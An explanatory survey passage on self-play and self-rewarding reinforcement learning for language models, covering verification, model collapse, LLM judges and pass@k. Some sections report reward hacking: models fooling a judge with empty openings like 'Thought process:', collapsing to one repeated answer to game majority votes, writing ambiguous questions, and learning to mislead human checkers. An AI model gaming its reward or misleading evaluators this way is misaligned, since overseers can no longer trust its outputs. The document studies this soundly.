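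| Propose, Solve, Verify, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | A proof checker | 6.5 | 25.3 | 11.0 with training on the seed problems alone |
| Explorer-Zero, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Saved states of simulated apps | 25.2 | 59.7 | 62.7 with RL on human-written tasks |

Absolute Zero's best-known claim is that it beat models trained on tens of thousands of human-curated examples. The model behind that claim scored 50.4%, 1.8 points above the strongest competitor. But it started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for code, while the competitor started from the ordinary version. When Absolute Zero also started from the ordinary version, it finished 1.8 points behind. That is still impressive for a model trained without curated problems.

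All of Absolute Zero's practice problems were about programs, yet the ordinary model gained 10.9 points in mathematics and only 3.2 in coding. Some of the mathematics gain may come from ability that the base model already had but rarely showed. Alibaba's instruction-trained version of the model scores 37.0% on the same mathematics tests, close to the 38.4% that Absolute Zero reached.

R-Zero reports its gains inconsistently. For mathematics, the abstract reports a gain of 6.5 points, but the main results table implies 7.4. For general reasoning, the abstract reports 7.5 points, but the table shows 4.8. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, most of the mathematics gain came without training the proposer. Questions from an untrained proposer raised the score from 48.6% to 52.1%, and the full method added only 1.6 points more.

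Wilf and colleagues report an improvement of up to 9.6 times from self-play. That figure comes from an experiment in which the methods practised on the test's own specifications, without human solutions, and the baseline did badly with only 78 problems to learn from. In a fairer comparison, where both methods started from 274 separate problems, self-play scored about 2.3 times as high as the baseline, which is still a large gain.

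Explorer-Zero came closer to matching RL on human tasks in AppWorld than in two text-based worlds, where Liu and colleagues used a model with four billion parameters. That model scored 85.1% on household tasks and 42.9% on science tasks with Explorer-Zero, compared with 95.7% and 49.6% with RL on human tasks. Self-play also worked as preparation for training on human tasks. The AppWorld model reached 69.2% after this further training, although it had 200 more updates than the model trained on human tasks alone.

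### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" in these papers means that no person wrote the problems or answers used during self-play, though the models still depend on outside resources to learn. Absolute Zero needs Python, which people built and which provides precise, reliable answers. Explorer-Zero needs simulated worlds that respond sensibly to every action. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents "without training data", relies on an external search environment. Wilf and colleagues do not claim to start from nothing, since their seed problems derive from human work.

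R-Zero has no such checker, so it depends most on what the base model already knows. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, where a checker is harder to find.

Gains depend heavily on the base model. Absolute Zero's average gain was 5.7 points with a three-billion-parameter coding model and about 13 with a 14-billion-parameter one. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it was only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points the same model gained from RL on curated problems. R-Zero added 5 to 7 points to Qwen models but only 2 to 3 to models descended from Llama. A proposer can only write the kinds of problems its pre-training has prepared it for, and a solver has to get some of them right before it can learn.

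Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, measured the variety of problems that models wrote with and without human examples. They used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. Without examples, 1,000 problems from DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, and other models scored lower. A pool of 175 human-written seed instructions scored 20.0 alone, and prompting a model with the whole pool raised its problems' score to 29.1.

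### Why the gains stop

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement came in the first round. The 4B model's mathematics score rose from 42.6% to 48.1% in that round, reached 49.1% by the third, and fell to 46.5% in the fourth. A 0.6B model peaked after the first round.

One cause is repetition, since a proposer that finds a type of question with the right difficulty can get more reward by repeating it than by looking for something new. R-Zero's penalty for similar wording discourages this, and removing it lowered mathematics scores by 3.3 points. But *R-Diverse*, an ICML 2026 paper, points out that the penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can return to old types in later rounds. Questions can also be worded differently but require the same reasoning.

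A proposer can also exploit its reward by writing ambiguous questions. If half the solver's answers follow one reading and half follow the other, the proposer earns the maximum reward under R-Zero's formula, and the question also passes the difficulty filter. Huang and colleagues found that the filter removes many bad questions with very low agreement among the solver's answers. Without the filter, the gain in general reasoning almost disappeared.

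Wrong answer keys become more common as the questions get harder. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer samples of 200 questions and treated its answers as correct. By that standard, R-Zero's keys, which are the solver's majority answers, were right 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so the exact figures are uncertain, but if they are roughly right, more than a third of the keys in the third round were wrong. Yu and colleagues saw a similar limit when models trained repeatedly on their own answers. A 7B mathematics model improved from 45.3% to 50.6% over three rounds, but further rounds helped little or made it worse.

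#### Measuring what is new in each round

Even correct answers stop helping if they contain nothing new. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, tried to measure this directly. After each round they train a small language model, with 160 million parameters, on the questions and answers from that round. They then use it to score the text of the next round. Text that resembles the earlier data is easy to predict, while unfamiliar text is harder. Their "learnable information gain" is

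$$C_t=\bar\ell(D_t)-\bar\ell(D_{t-1}),$$

where $D_t$ is the data from round $t$ and $\bar\ell$ is the average negative log probability per token under the small model trained on round $t-1$. If that model fitted its data perfectly, the gain would equal

$$C_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t\,\|\,P_{t-1})+H(P_t)-H(P_{t-1}),$$

where $P_t$ is the distribution of the round's data and $H$ is its entropy. A value near zero can therefore mean that the data barely changed, or that they changed while becoming less varied. The measure has nothing to do with truth, and a round of unfamiliar nonsense would score highly.

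Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base. The gain reached zero in round 3. Accuracy on 500 held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

They found the same rise and decline in all six methods they tested, including Absolute Zero, so reliable answer keys do not prevent it. In every case, the gain fell below a warning level, set at a tenth of the first round's gain, one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that level raised the average final accuracy of the six runs from 39.0% to 46.3%. This stopping rule is useful because it needs no test set, but it mostly prevents decline and does not by itself sustain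 improvement.

#### Mistakes that survive a correct computation

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, asked whether running code protects a model from its own mistakes. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to misread "at most 7" as "less than 7", then had it write word problems and programs to compute the answers. Finally, they trained it on its own solutions that matched the programs' answers.

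The list 3, 5, 7, 9 contains three numbers that are at most 7. The model misread "at most 7" as "less than 7" and wrote a program that counted only 3 and 5. Python ran the program correctly and returned the wrong answer, 2. The model made the same mistake in all 431 problems of this type that the researchers could check in the first round of one run. After three rounds of training on answer keys produced this way, it gave the correct answer at most 3% of the time.

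When a copy of the model without the planted mistake wrote the answer programs, the correct rate rose to between 23% and 58% in four runs. In one run that continued for six rounds, it reached 88%. The test is optimistic because the researchers knew that the second model did not share the mistake, whereas in ordinary self-play nobody knows which model to trust.

Running the code did correct some of the model's mistakes about Python. For example, the base model usually rounded 54.5 to 55, while Python rounds it to 54. Execution exposed this error because the question was about what the code does. Absolute Zero's deduction problems are also about what code does, since the solver sees the program. The danger is greater when a problem depends on the meaning of a sentence.

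A correct answer key may not be enough either. Like the difficulty rewards, Chauhan and colleagues' filter discards problems that the solver never gets right. When they planted another mistake that the model made in about 99% of attempts, almost no corrective problems passed the filter. In one six-round run, the rate of the mistake barely changed.

The corrections also had side effects. After learning that "at most 8" includes 8, the model sometimes counted 9 as well if 8 was missing from the list. By the third round, this kind of overcounting appeared in 18% to 38% of attempts at such questions. Only 4 in 10,924 of the proposers' questions had the limit missing, so the training data did little to discourage the new mistake. The experiments used one small model and targeted four mistakes, two of them planted, so they can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

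### Model collapse

The decline in self-play resembles a more general problem called model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024 (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*). They trained a model on text written by people, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. Over the generations, the models lost the rare parts of the original data, and their output became less varied and less accurate.

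Rare material disappears because a sample can miss it. If a fact appears in one document in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on that sample cannot learn the fact, and neither can the models trained on its output. Small errors in each model add to the loss.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues answered the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that this result depends on replacing the earlier data with each generation's output. When they kept the original human data and added the generated data to it, the models did not collapse. The difference matters in practice because developers have little reason to discard the text they already have.

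Filtering also changes the outcome. Shumailov and colleagues trained models on unchecked output from earlier models, whereas self-play can check its output with a proof checker or Python. Wilf and colleagues found that verification was essential to their gains. They also kept every earlier problem in the pool and restarted the solver from its original parameters in each round.

Even so, filtering alone does not guarantee variety, as the decline in Wang and colleagues' 15-round experiment shows. When they stopped self-play and added external problems similar to those the model had failed, its average mathematics score rose from 53.6% to 55.7%. Huang and colleagues found that training on human-labelled problems worked better after R-Zero than on its own, by 2.4 points for the 4B model and 3.7 for the 8B model. Self-play looks more useful as a supplement to human data than as a replacement.

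### How far self-play has run

Explorer-Zero used the largest model in these experiments, with 30 billion parameters, and its self-play stage lasted 200 updates. Absolute Zero's 7B and 14B models kept improving on problems similar to their practice problems beyond 200 updates, while the 3B model levelled off. R-Zero improved for three rounds, or 45 updates, in Huang and colleagues' experiments and for four rounds in Wang and colleagues' longer run. By comparison, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 updates on questions written by people.

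## Models that grade their own answers

Absolute Zero uses Python to grade answers, while R-Zero uses its own solver's majority answers. The table lists common sources of reward from least to most dependent on the model being trained.

| Source of the reward | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Any step that breaks the formal rules | A theorem or specification that states the wrong thing |
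| Test suite | Wrong outputs on the inputs it tries | Errors on other inputs |
| Answer key | A wrong final answer | Bad reasoning that ends in the right answer |
| Separate judge model | Flaws in proofs, explanations and writing that the judge can recognise | Errors beyond the judge's ability, and bad answers in a style it likes |
| The model as its own judge | Mistakes it notices when it rereads an answer | Mistakes it makes both as writer and as judge |
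| Majority vote | Mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next | Mistakes that most attempts share |
| The model's own confidence | Attempts in which the model was unsure | Confident mistakes |

A proof checker applies the same rules even as training changes the model. In the last three rows, the model produces both the answer and the grade, so training changes both. A confidence reward is the extreme case, since it rewards the model just for giving high probabilities to the tokens it writes. An independent grader isn't always more accurate, though. On a long multiplication, a majority vote of the model's own answers may well be more reliable than a weak judge from another company.

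### Judging better than answering

Self-grading can help when a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. Solving a sudoku takes a search, for example, but checking a finished grid only takes a look at each row, column and box. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, which appeared at the ICLR 2025 conference, turned this idea into something they could measure. A model writes many answers, grades them and keeps those with good grades. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all of them:

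$$\operatorname{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f).$$

Here $f$ is the model that answers, $g$ is the model that grades, $\hat u_g$ is the grade, and $w$ turns the grade into a weight, such as 1 for keeping an answer and 0 for dropping it. $J$ is the true average score, which the researchers compute from an answer key withheld from the model. In self-grading, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

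Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 attempts right, and as a judge it accepts 30 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 it keeps, 60% are right, compared with 40% of all attempts, so the gap is 20 points. If it accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the kept answers would still be 40% right and the gap would be zero. A model can therefore be a poor judge and still have a positive gap, as long as it accepts a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

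Song and colleagues measured how much accuracy base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families gain by filtering their answers with their own grades. On factual questions, the gain was almost zero. Qwen2-72B answered 41% correctly, and filtering added less than a point, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact has nothing to check its answer against. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. The Qwen2 models with seven billion parameters or fewer gained practically nothing on sudoku, even though checking a grid is easy for a person. Song and colleagues suspect that these models can't reason well enough to check a grid, and that their pre-training included plenty of mathematics checking but little sudoku checking.

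A stronger judge widens the gap, while a stronger answerer narrows it because its remaining errors are harder to spot. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on school word problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whether the models had 7 billion or 72 billion parameters. The models also became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts, possibly because they were rejecting rare correct answers. Two of them improved more in the first round than the gap could explain, because they had learned to put their answers in the required format.

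### Training on the majority vote

Majority-vote training, which R-Zero also uses, takes the model's most common answer to a problem as the key. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, three attempts vote, and each attempt is right with probability $p$. The vote is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

At 60% accuracy this is $0.216+0.432$, or 64.8%. At 40% it is $0.064+0.288$, or 35.2%. The difference widens with more votes, and with 11 the figures are about 75% and 25%.

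Training on the vote strengthens whichever answer leads. If all three attempts agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so only two-to-one splits change the model. The right answer wins two to one with probability $3p^2(1-p)$ and loses two to one with probability $3p(1-p)^2$, so it wins a fraction $p$ of the splits. At 60% accuracy, 60% of the updates favour the right answer, and its lead tends to grow. At 40%, most updates favour the wrong answer, so its lead tends to grow instead.

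*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this kind of error, in which the model's most likely answer is wrong, from bad luck in a small sample. Sampling more attempts corrects only the second. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the right answer to a hard problem is often in the minority, and the vote then discards it. One remedy is outside evidence. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tool checks can overturn a popular wrong answer before training reinforces it.

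#### Test-Time RL

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a test without using the answers. For each question, 64 attempts voted on the key, and GRPO trained the model on 32 of them. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% to 40.2% | 4.6% to 10.0% |
| AMC, an easier school competition | 35.6% to 68.1% | 23.3% to 32.3% |
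| MATH-500 | 46.7% to 83.4% | 48.6% to 63.7% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 29.1% to 27.7% | 30.8% to 34.1% |

A model can exceed the accuracy of its first majority vote, because the vote improves along with the model. On the AMC questions, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy ended up more than 20 percentage points above that of its original majority vote. On MATH-500, Zuo and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own votes improved it almost as much as training it on the same questions with the true answers.

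These gains are surprising, since only 37% of the AIME answer keys were right at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were nevertheless correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them didn't match the key even when the key was wrong, so they correctly received zero. But training can still reinforce wrong answers when most rewards are correct. Suppose that 11 of 64 attempts give the same wrong answer, five give the right one, and the other 48 give assorted wrong answers. The vote then gives the correct reward to 48 attempts, or 75%, but reinforces only the 11 that share the same wrong answer. Progress therefore has to come mostly from problems on which the vote was right.

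Some of the improvement may not be mathematical. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 45 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 17 on the hardest. But before training it had scored only 26% on the easiest problems and 36% on those of medium difficulty, so something other than difficulty must have been holding it back. Its attempts on the easiest problems also shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072, so it had probably learned to finish its answers within the limit.

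#### Collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran majority-vote training for longer, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 32 attempts per problem. They tested the model on problems outside the training set. With two of their three training sets, it reached about the same peak accuracy as a model trained on true answers. With the third, the 17,398 problems ByteDance collected for DAPO, it improved as fast at first, but it peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then got much worse, while the model trained on true answers kept improving.

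The reward shot up at the moment of collapse, when the model began to write essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues explain that this strategy is optimal because the vote rewards agreement, and giving the same answer every time guarantees it. The collapse is also hard to escape, since the advantages are all zero once every attempt agrees. The model also collapsed on one of the other training sets when it was trained for more than two passes through the data. Stopping early avoids the collapse, but Shafayat and colleagues chose the stopping point using a small set of problems with known answers, which brings back some of the outside information the method was meant to replace.

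### Improvement from random rewards

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in both of these experiments, can improve even when the reward is unrelated to the answer. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewards for matching a wrong answer by 24.1, and majority-vote rewards by 27.1, only about six points more than random rewards.

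In theory, random rewards should do nothing. If the score $R$ is independent of the attempt $y$, the policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]=\mathbb{E}[R]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]=0,$$

because the probabilities of all attempts always add up to 1. The explanation in the ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* is clipping, which restrains the growth of rare tokens more than that of common ones. Random updates then strengthen whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its reasoning in the form of computer code, and it happens to be more accurate when it does. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers with such code rose from about 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards.

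*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, sets out two rival explanations. One is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pre-training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) accordingly proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. The other explanation is the model's strength, since a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. The review leaves the question open.

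Contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found them on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two versions of OLMo-2, an openly documented model: one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more selective data. Both versions trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the attempts, the later one gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 0.6. The difference must therefore come from what each version had already learned.

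The averages in this experiment matter more than the best runs. The later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point average gain. The other 15 runs gained less than half a point each on average. Picking the best run also requires a test with known correct answers.

Given these results, a claim that a model has taught itself mathematics needs several controls. The experiment needs a baseline trained with random rewards, to show how much improvement comes from the training procedure alone. It also needs a second model family, because Llama and OLMo-2 improved little or got worse on MATH-500 with random rewards. The test problems should be newer than the model, because Qwen's gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that a model trained with RL should at least beat the same model before RL with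 a few worked examples in its prompt, a comparison that needs no extra training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that small changes in prompt format can substantially shift the Qwen mathematics models' starting scores, so prompts also need to be chosen carefully.

Zuo and colleagues' results hold up in part, since Llama 3.1 8B also gained 15 points on MATH-500. Shafayat and colleagues used only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so their early gains are harder to interpret. The collapse they found is more convincing, because the model trained on true answers did not collapse.

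### Models as judges

Voting works only for short answers that software can compare, which rules out essays, summaries and most proofs. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues instead had Llama 2 70B judge its own writing. The model wrote several responses to each prompt and scored them out of five according to written criteria. The researchers then trained it on its highest- and lowest-scoring responses using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. Two rounds raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its judgments agreed slightly better with people's. But its responses more than doubled in length, and the model that judges AlpacaEval tends to favour long responses.

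Models grade their own answers generously. When Song and colleagues asked base models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10.

#### Convincing the judge

Training a model against a judge rewards whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a run in which the judge, a large Qwen model, compared answers with a reference solution. The model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings such as "Thought process:". The judge often marked these as correct, and even a single colon could earn a reward.

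Other failures are harder to notice because the answers look better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with rewards based on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to check the answers. Training made the models more convincing to people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems.

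Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested persuasion with self-play in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). A model judge became somewhat more accurate when two copies of a model learned to argue opposite sides of a question, but not when a single model learned to persuade the judge unopposed. An opponent gains by pointing out errors, whereas a lone persuader gains as much from a convincing wrong answer as from a right one.

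*Checking the Checkers* reports that a model too weak to produce the kind of answer that fools a checker can't learn to exploit that checker. It also reports that Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking that Qwen models of similar size learned. A judge that seems safe with a weak model may therefore fail with a stronger one. Reward hacking has also appeared in deployed models.

#### A trained judge for proofs

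DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training, but for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) it trained a verifier model to grade them. Experts scored a set of model-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. RL then rewarded the verifier for listing a proof's errors and matching the experts' score. The verifier could still reach the right score by inventing errors, so DeepSeek trained another grader to check whether the listed errors were real.

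The proof writer received most of its reward from the verifier's score and the rest for assessing its own proof accurately. It therefore received more reward for reporting an error than for claiming that the same proof was flawless. As the writer improved, its proofs became harder to grade. DeepSeek responded by running the verifier many times on each new proof and training the verifier on the combined result. In the last rounds, this process replaced the human experts.

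The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, using a large amount of computing power per problem. The method still depends on people, since the verifier's standards originally came from expert scores. It is easier to apply to proofs than to essays, because experts largely agree on what counts as an error in a proof.

### Rewards without a judge

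*G-Zero* replaces the judge with a measure of how much a hint changes an answer. A proposer writes a request, such as a question or a writing task, and a hint. A second model, the generator, answers without the hint. Software then calculates how much less likely that answer would have been with the hint in the prompt:

$$\delta=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log\pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\log\pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\big],$$

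where $q$ is the request, $h$ is the hint, and $a$ is the unaided answer of $T$ tokens. If the hint cut the probability of every token from 0.5 to 0.25, $\delta$ would be 0.69. GRPO rewards the proposer for a large $\delta$, with penalties for long hints and repeated questions. The generator also answers with the hint in view, and DPO trains it to prefer that answer to its unaided one.

The method's weakness is that $\delta$ measures how much a hint changes the answer, not whether the answer improves. A misleading hint would also change the answer, and DPO would then train the generator to prefer the worse answer. The method's theoretical guarantee depends on such errors being rare. Software keeps only the pairs in the lower half of $\delta$, partly to exclude hints that give the solution away.

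The gains are small. After two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Four of the seven are versions of the same instruction-following test. The paper's introduction cites a gain of 5.2 points on the 2025 AIME, which was Qwen's, and one of 3.7 on AlpacaEval, which was Llama's. Qwen's AlpacaEval score fell by 0.5, and Llama gained only 0.2 on the AIME. R-Zero lowered the average for both models, although it improved Qwen's mathematics more than this method did.

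#### Turning writing into a guessing game

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR), which changes the task so that software can check the answer to at least one question about it. In the paper's version, SpyRL, the model controls five players who summarise the same report. Four see all of it, and one, the spy, sees a copy with 20% missing. The players then read all five summaries and vote on who the spy is. Software can check every vote because it assigned the role.

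A player that votes correctly earns 1. A writer's reward depends on how many votes it attracts:

$$r_{\text{spy}}=-\beta(m_{\text{spy}}-\bar m),\qquad r_j=\frac{\beta}{4}(m_{\text{spy}}-\bar m)-\lambda(m_j-\bar m),$$

where $m$ is a player's number of votes, $\bar m$ is the average for the four ordinary players, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of each part. Suppose the spy gets three votes and one ordinary player gets two. With $\beta=\lambda=1$, the spy earns −2.5, the suspected player earns −0.875, and the other three earn 1.125 each. The rewards add up to zero.

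Only the voters' reward is verifiable in the usual sense. The writers' reward comes from the model's own votes, so a poor summary is still rewarded if it arouses no suspicion, and the spy gets a higher reward by hiding the gaps in its information. The votes were still informative, because over 100 games the players that received more votes tended to have written the texts that GPT-4o ranked lower.

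SpyRL's results are much stronger than G-Zero's, though the tests differ. GPT-4o chose the trained Qwen3-4B's summaries of government reports over the untrained model's in 74.6% of comparisons. In a blind test of creative writing, ten doctoral students preferred the trained model's work in 80% to 85% of comparisons. SpyRL won 48% to 49% of comparisons against a model trained with GPT-4o as its judge, which is close to a tie, and saved about $900 in judging costs. The summaries were also scored for overlap with reference summaries, but neither that score nor the preference comparisons directly measure whether the summaries' claims are true.

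The game also worked in mathematics, where players write and solve a problem based on a partly hidden text. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 68.2% to 79.5%. When Wang and colleagues trained only the writers and not the voters, accuracy stalled at about 72%. They attribute this to the voters no longer being able to tell the answers apart as the answers improved.

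## Whether the training adds new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve problems that its base model could not, or only makes it more reliable on problems that the base model could already solve occasionally. The answer matters for a model that trains on its own output, because training that only makes existing abilities more reliable eventually runs out of things to improve.

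If training raises a model's accuracy from 30% to 60%, the model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more consistent on problems it sometimes solved before. To distinguish these cases, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem, both before and after training, and measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

### Pass@k and the capability boundary

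Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. After RL, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second never. The average scores are as follows:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 4 | 19% | 50% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times as accurate as the base model with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts. The trained model is therefore better for most users, while the base model is better for someone who can easily check answers and has the compute to run 64 attempts.

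In practice, researchers sample $n$ attempts at a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ include a correct one. If 3 of 64 attempts are correct, pass@16 is 58%.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extended the measure to agents, which can search or use other tools before they answer. Its metric, PASS@(k,T), gives an agent $k$ attempts with up to $T$ rounds of tool use in each. An agent's capability boundary at depth $T$ is the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. RL expands capability if the trained agent's boundary contains a problem outside the base agent's. It improves efficiency on a problem that both agents can solve if the trained agent solves it more often in one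 attempt. In the example above, RL improved efficiency on the first problem, removed the second from the boundary, and added none.

This definition of the boundary is not very useful if taken literally, because a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually write any answer that fits within its length limit. Experiments can only test a finite number of attempts, so any claim about a boundary applies only to a particular number. Zhai and colleagues stopped at 64, and a problem with no correct answer in 64 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 4.6%, at the 95% confidence level.

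### The narrow view and the wide view

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the narrow view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In mathematics, the trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt rose during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

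Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base models were to generate the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base models could already produce them. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. With each one, the trained model's accuracy in one attempt stayed well below the share of problems the base model solved within 256 attempts, so RL had not made full use of the base model's existing abilities. Distillation from a stronger model did better, and often let the distilled model solve problems that its base model could not.

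People who think the training adds new abilities usually cite ProRL, a method for prolonged RL that Liu, Diao and colleagues published in 2025. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, ordinary runs stall after a few hundred updates because the KL penalty ties the policy to a fixed reference model. The further the policy has moved from that model, the more the penalty can outweigh the reward. With DeepSeek's setting of $\beta=0.001$, for example, a token 1,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference model would receive a correction of about +1, as large as the advantage of a correct attempt when half the attempts in its group are correct.

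ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimizer's memory of earlier updates. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains the need for such resets with one run whose score on a set of programming problems dropped sharply when training was simply extended. A reset of the same kind restored stability. Liu, Diao and colleagues report that training prolonged in this way expands the range of problems a model can solve.

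The two results are compatible because Yue and colleagues tested models from training runs of ordinary length. One of their programming models, for instance, had trained for 832 updates. Their conclusion covers only current methods, and they suggest that continued scaling and interaction with an environment over many turns might overcome the limit they found.

### Gains on some tests and losses on others

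Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns in the same model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 updates, then sampled 1,024 attempts at every test problem. The scores before and after RL were:

| Test | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0% to 87.1% | 97.8% to 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% to 33.5% | 90.0% to 83.3% |
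| AIME 2025 | 12.0% to 24.0% | 76.7% to 83.3% |
| CodeContests, programming | 19.7% to 25.8% | 63.1% to 63.7% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 36.7% to 46.0% | 100% to 97.5% |
| BoxNet, planning | 3.8% to 9.9% | 34.0% to 51.0% |

Accuracy with one attempt rose on every test, while pass@1024 rose on three and fell on three. Most of the changes in pass@1024 are too small to mean much. On each of the two AIME tests, the change comes from two of the 30 problems, and three of those four problems had only one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues calculate that a change this large would arise by chance half the time.

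The BoxNet result is more convincing evidence of new abilities. BoxNet tasks require a model to plan moves that bring coloured boxes to their targets. After mathematics training, the number of tasks solved at least once rose from 34 to 51 out of 100. For Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already had post-training, the same training raised the number from 16 to 30, even though accuracy with one attempt fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. On one task, which requires moving a box to an adjacent square before delivering it, Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts before RL and succeeded 749 times afterwards. Its original success rate was therefore probably below 0.29%, which would mean RL made success at least 250 times as likely.

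Some losses were equally clear. When Cheng and colleagues added programming problems to Qwen's training, the model became more accurate on CodeContests when given one attempt, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell from 238 to 228 out of 377. One of the lost problems was to add up the differences between all pairs in a long list of numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. One of its correct programs sorted the list first, which makes the calculation fast. The trained model failed every time because all its programs were too slow.

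#### Lucky guesses

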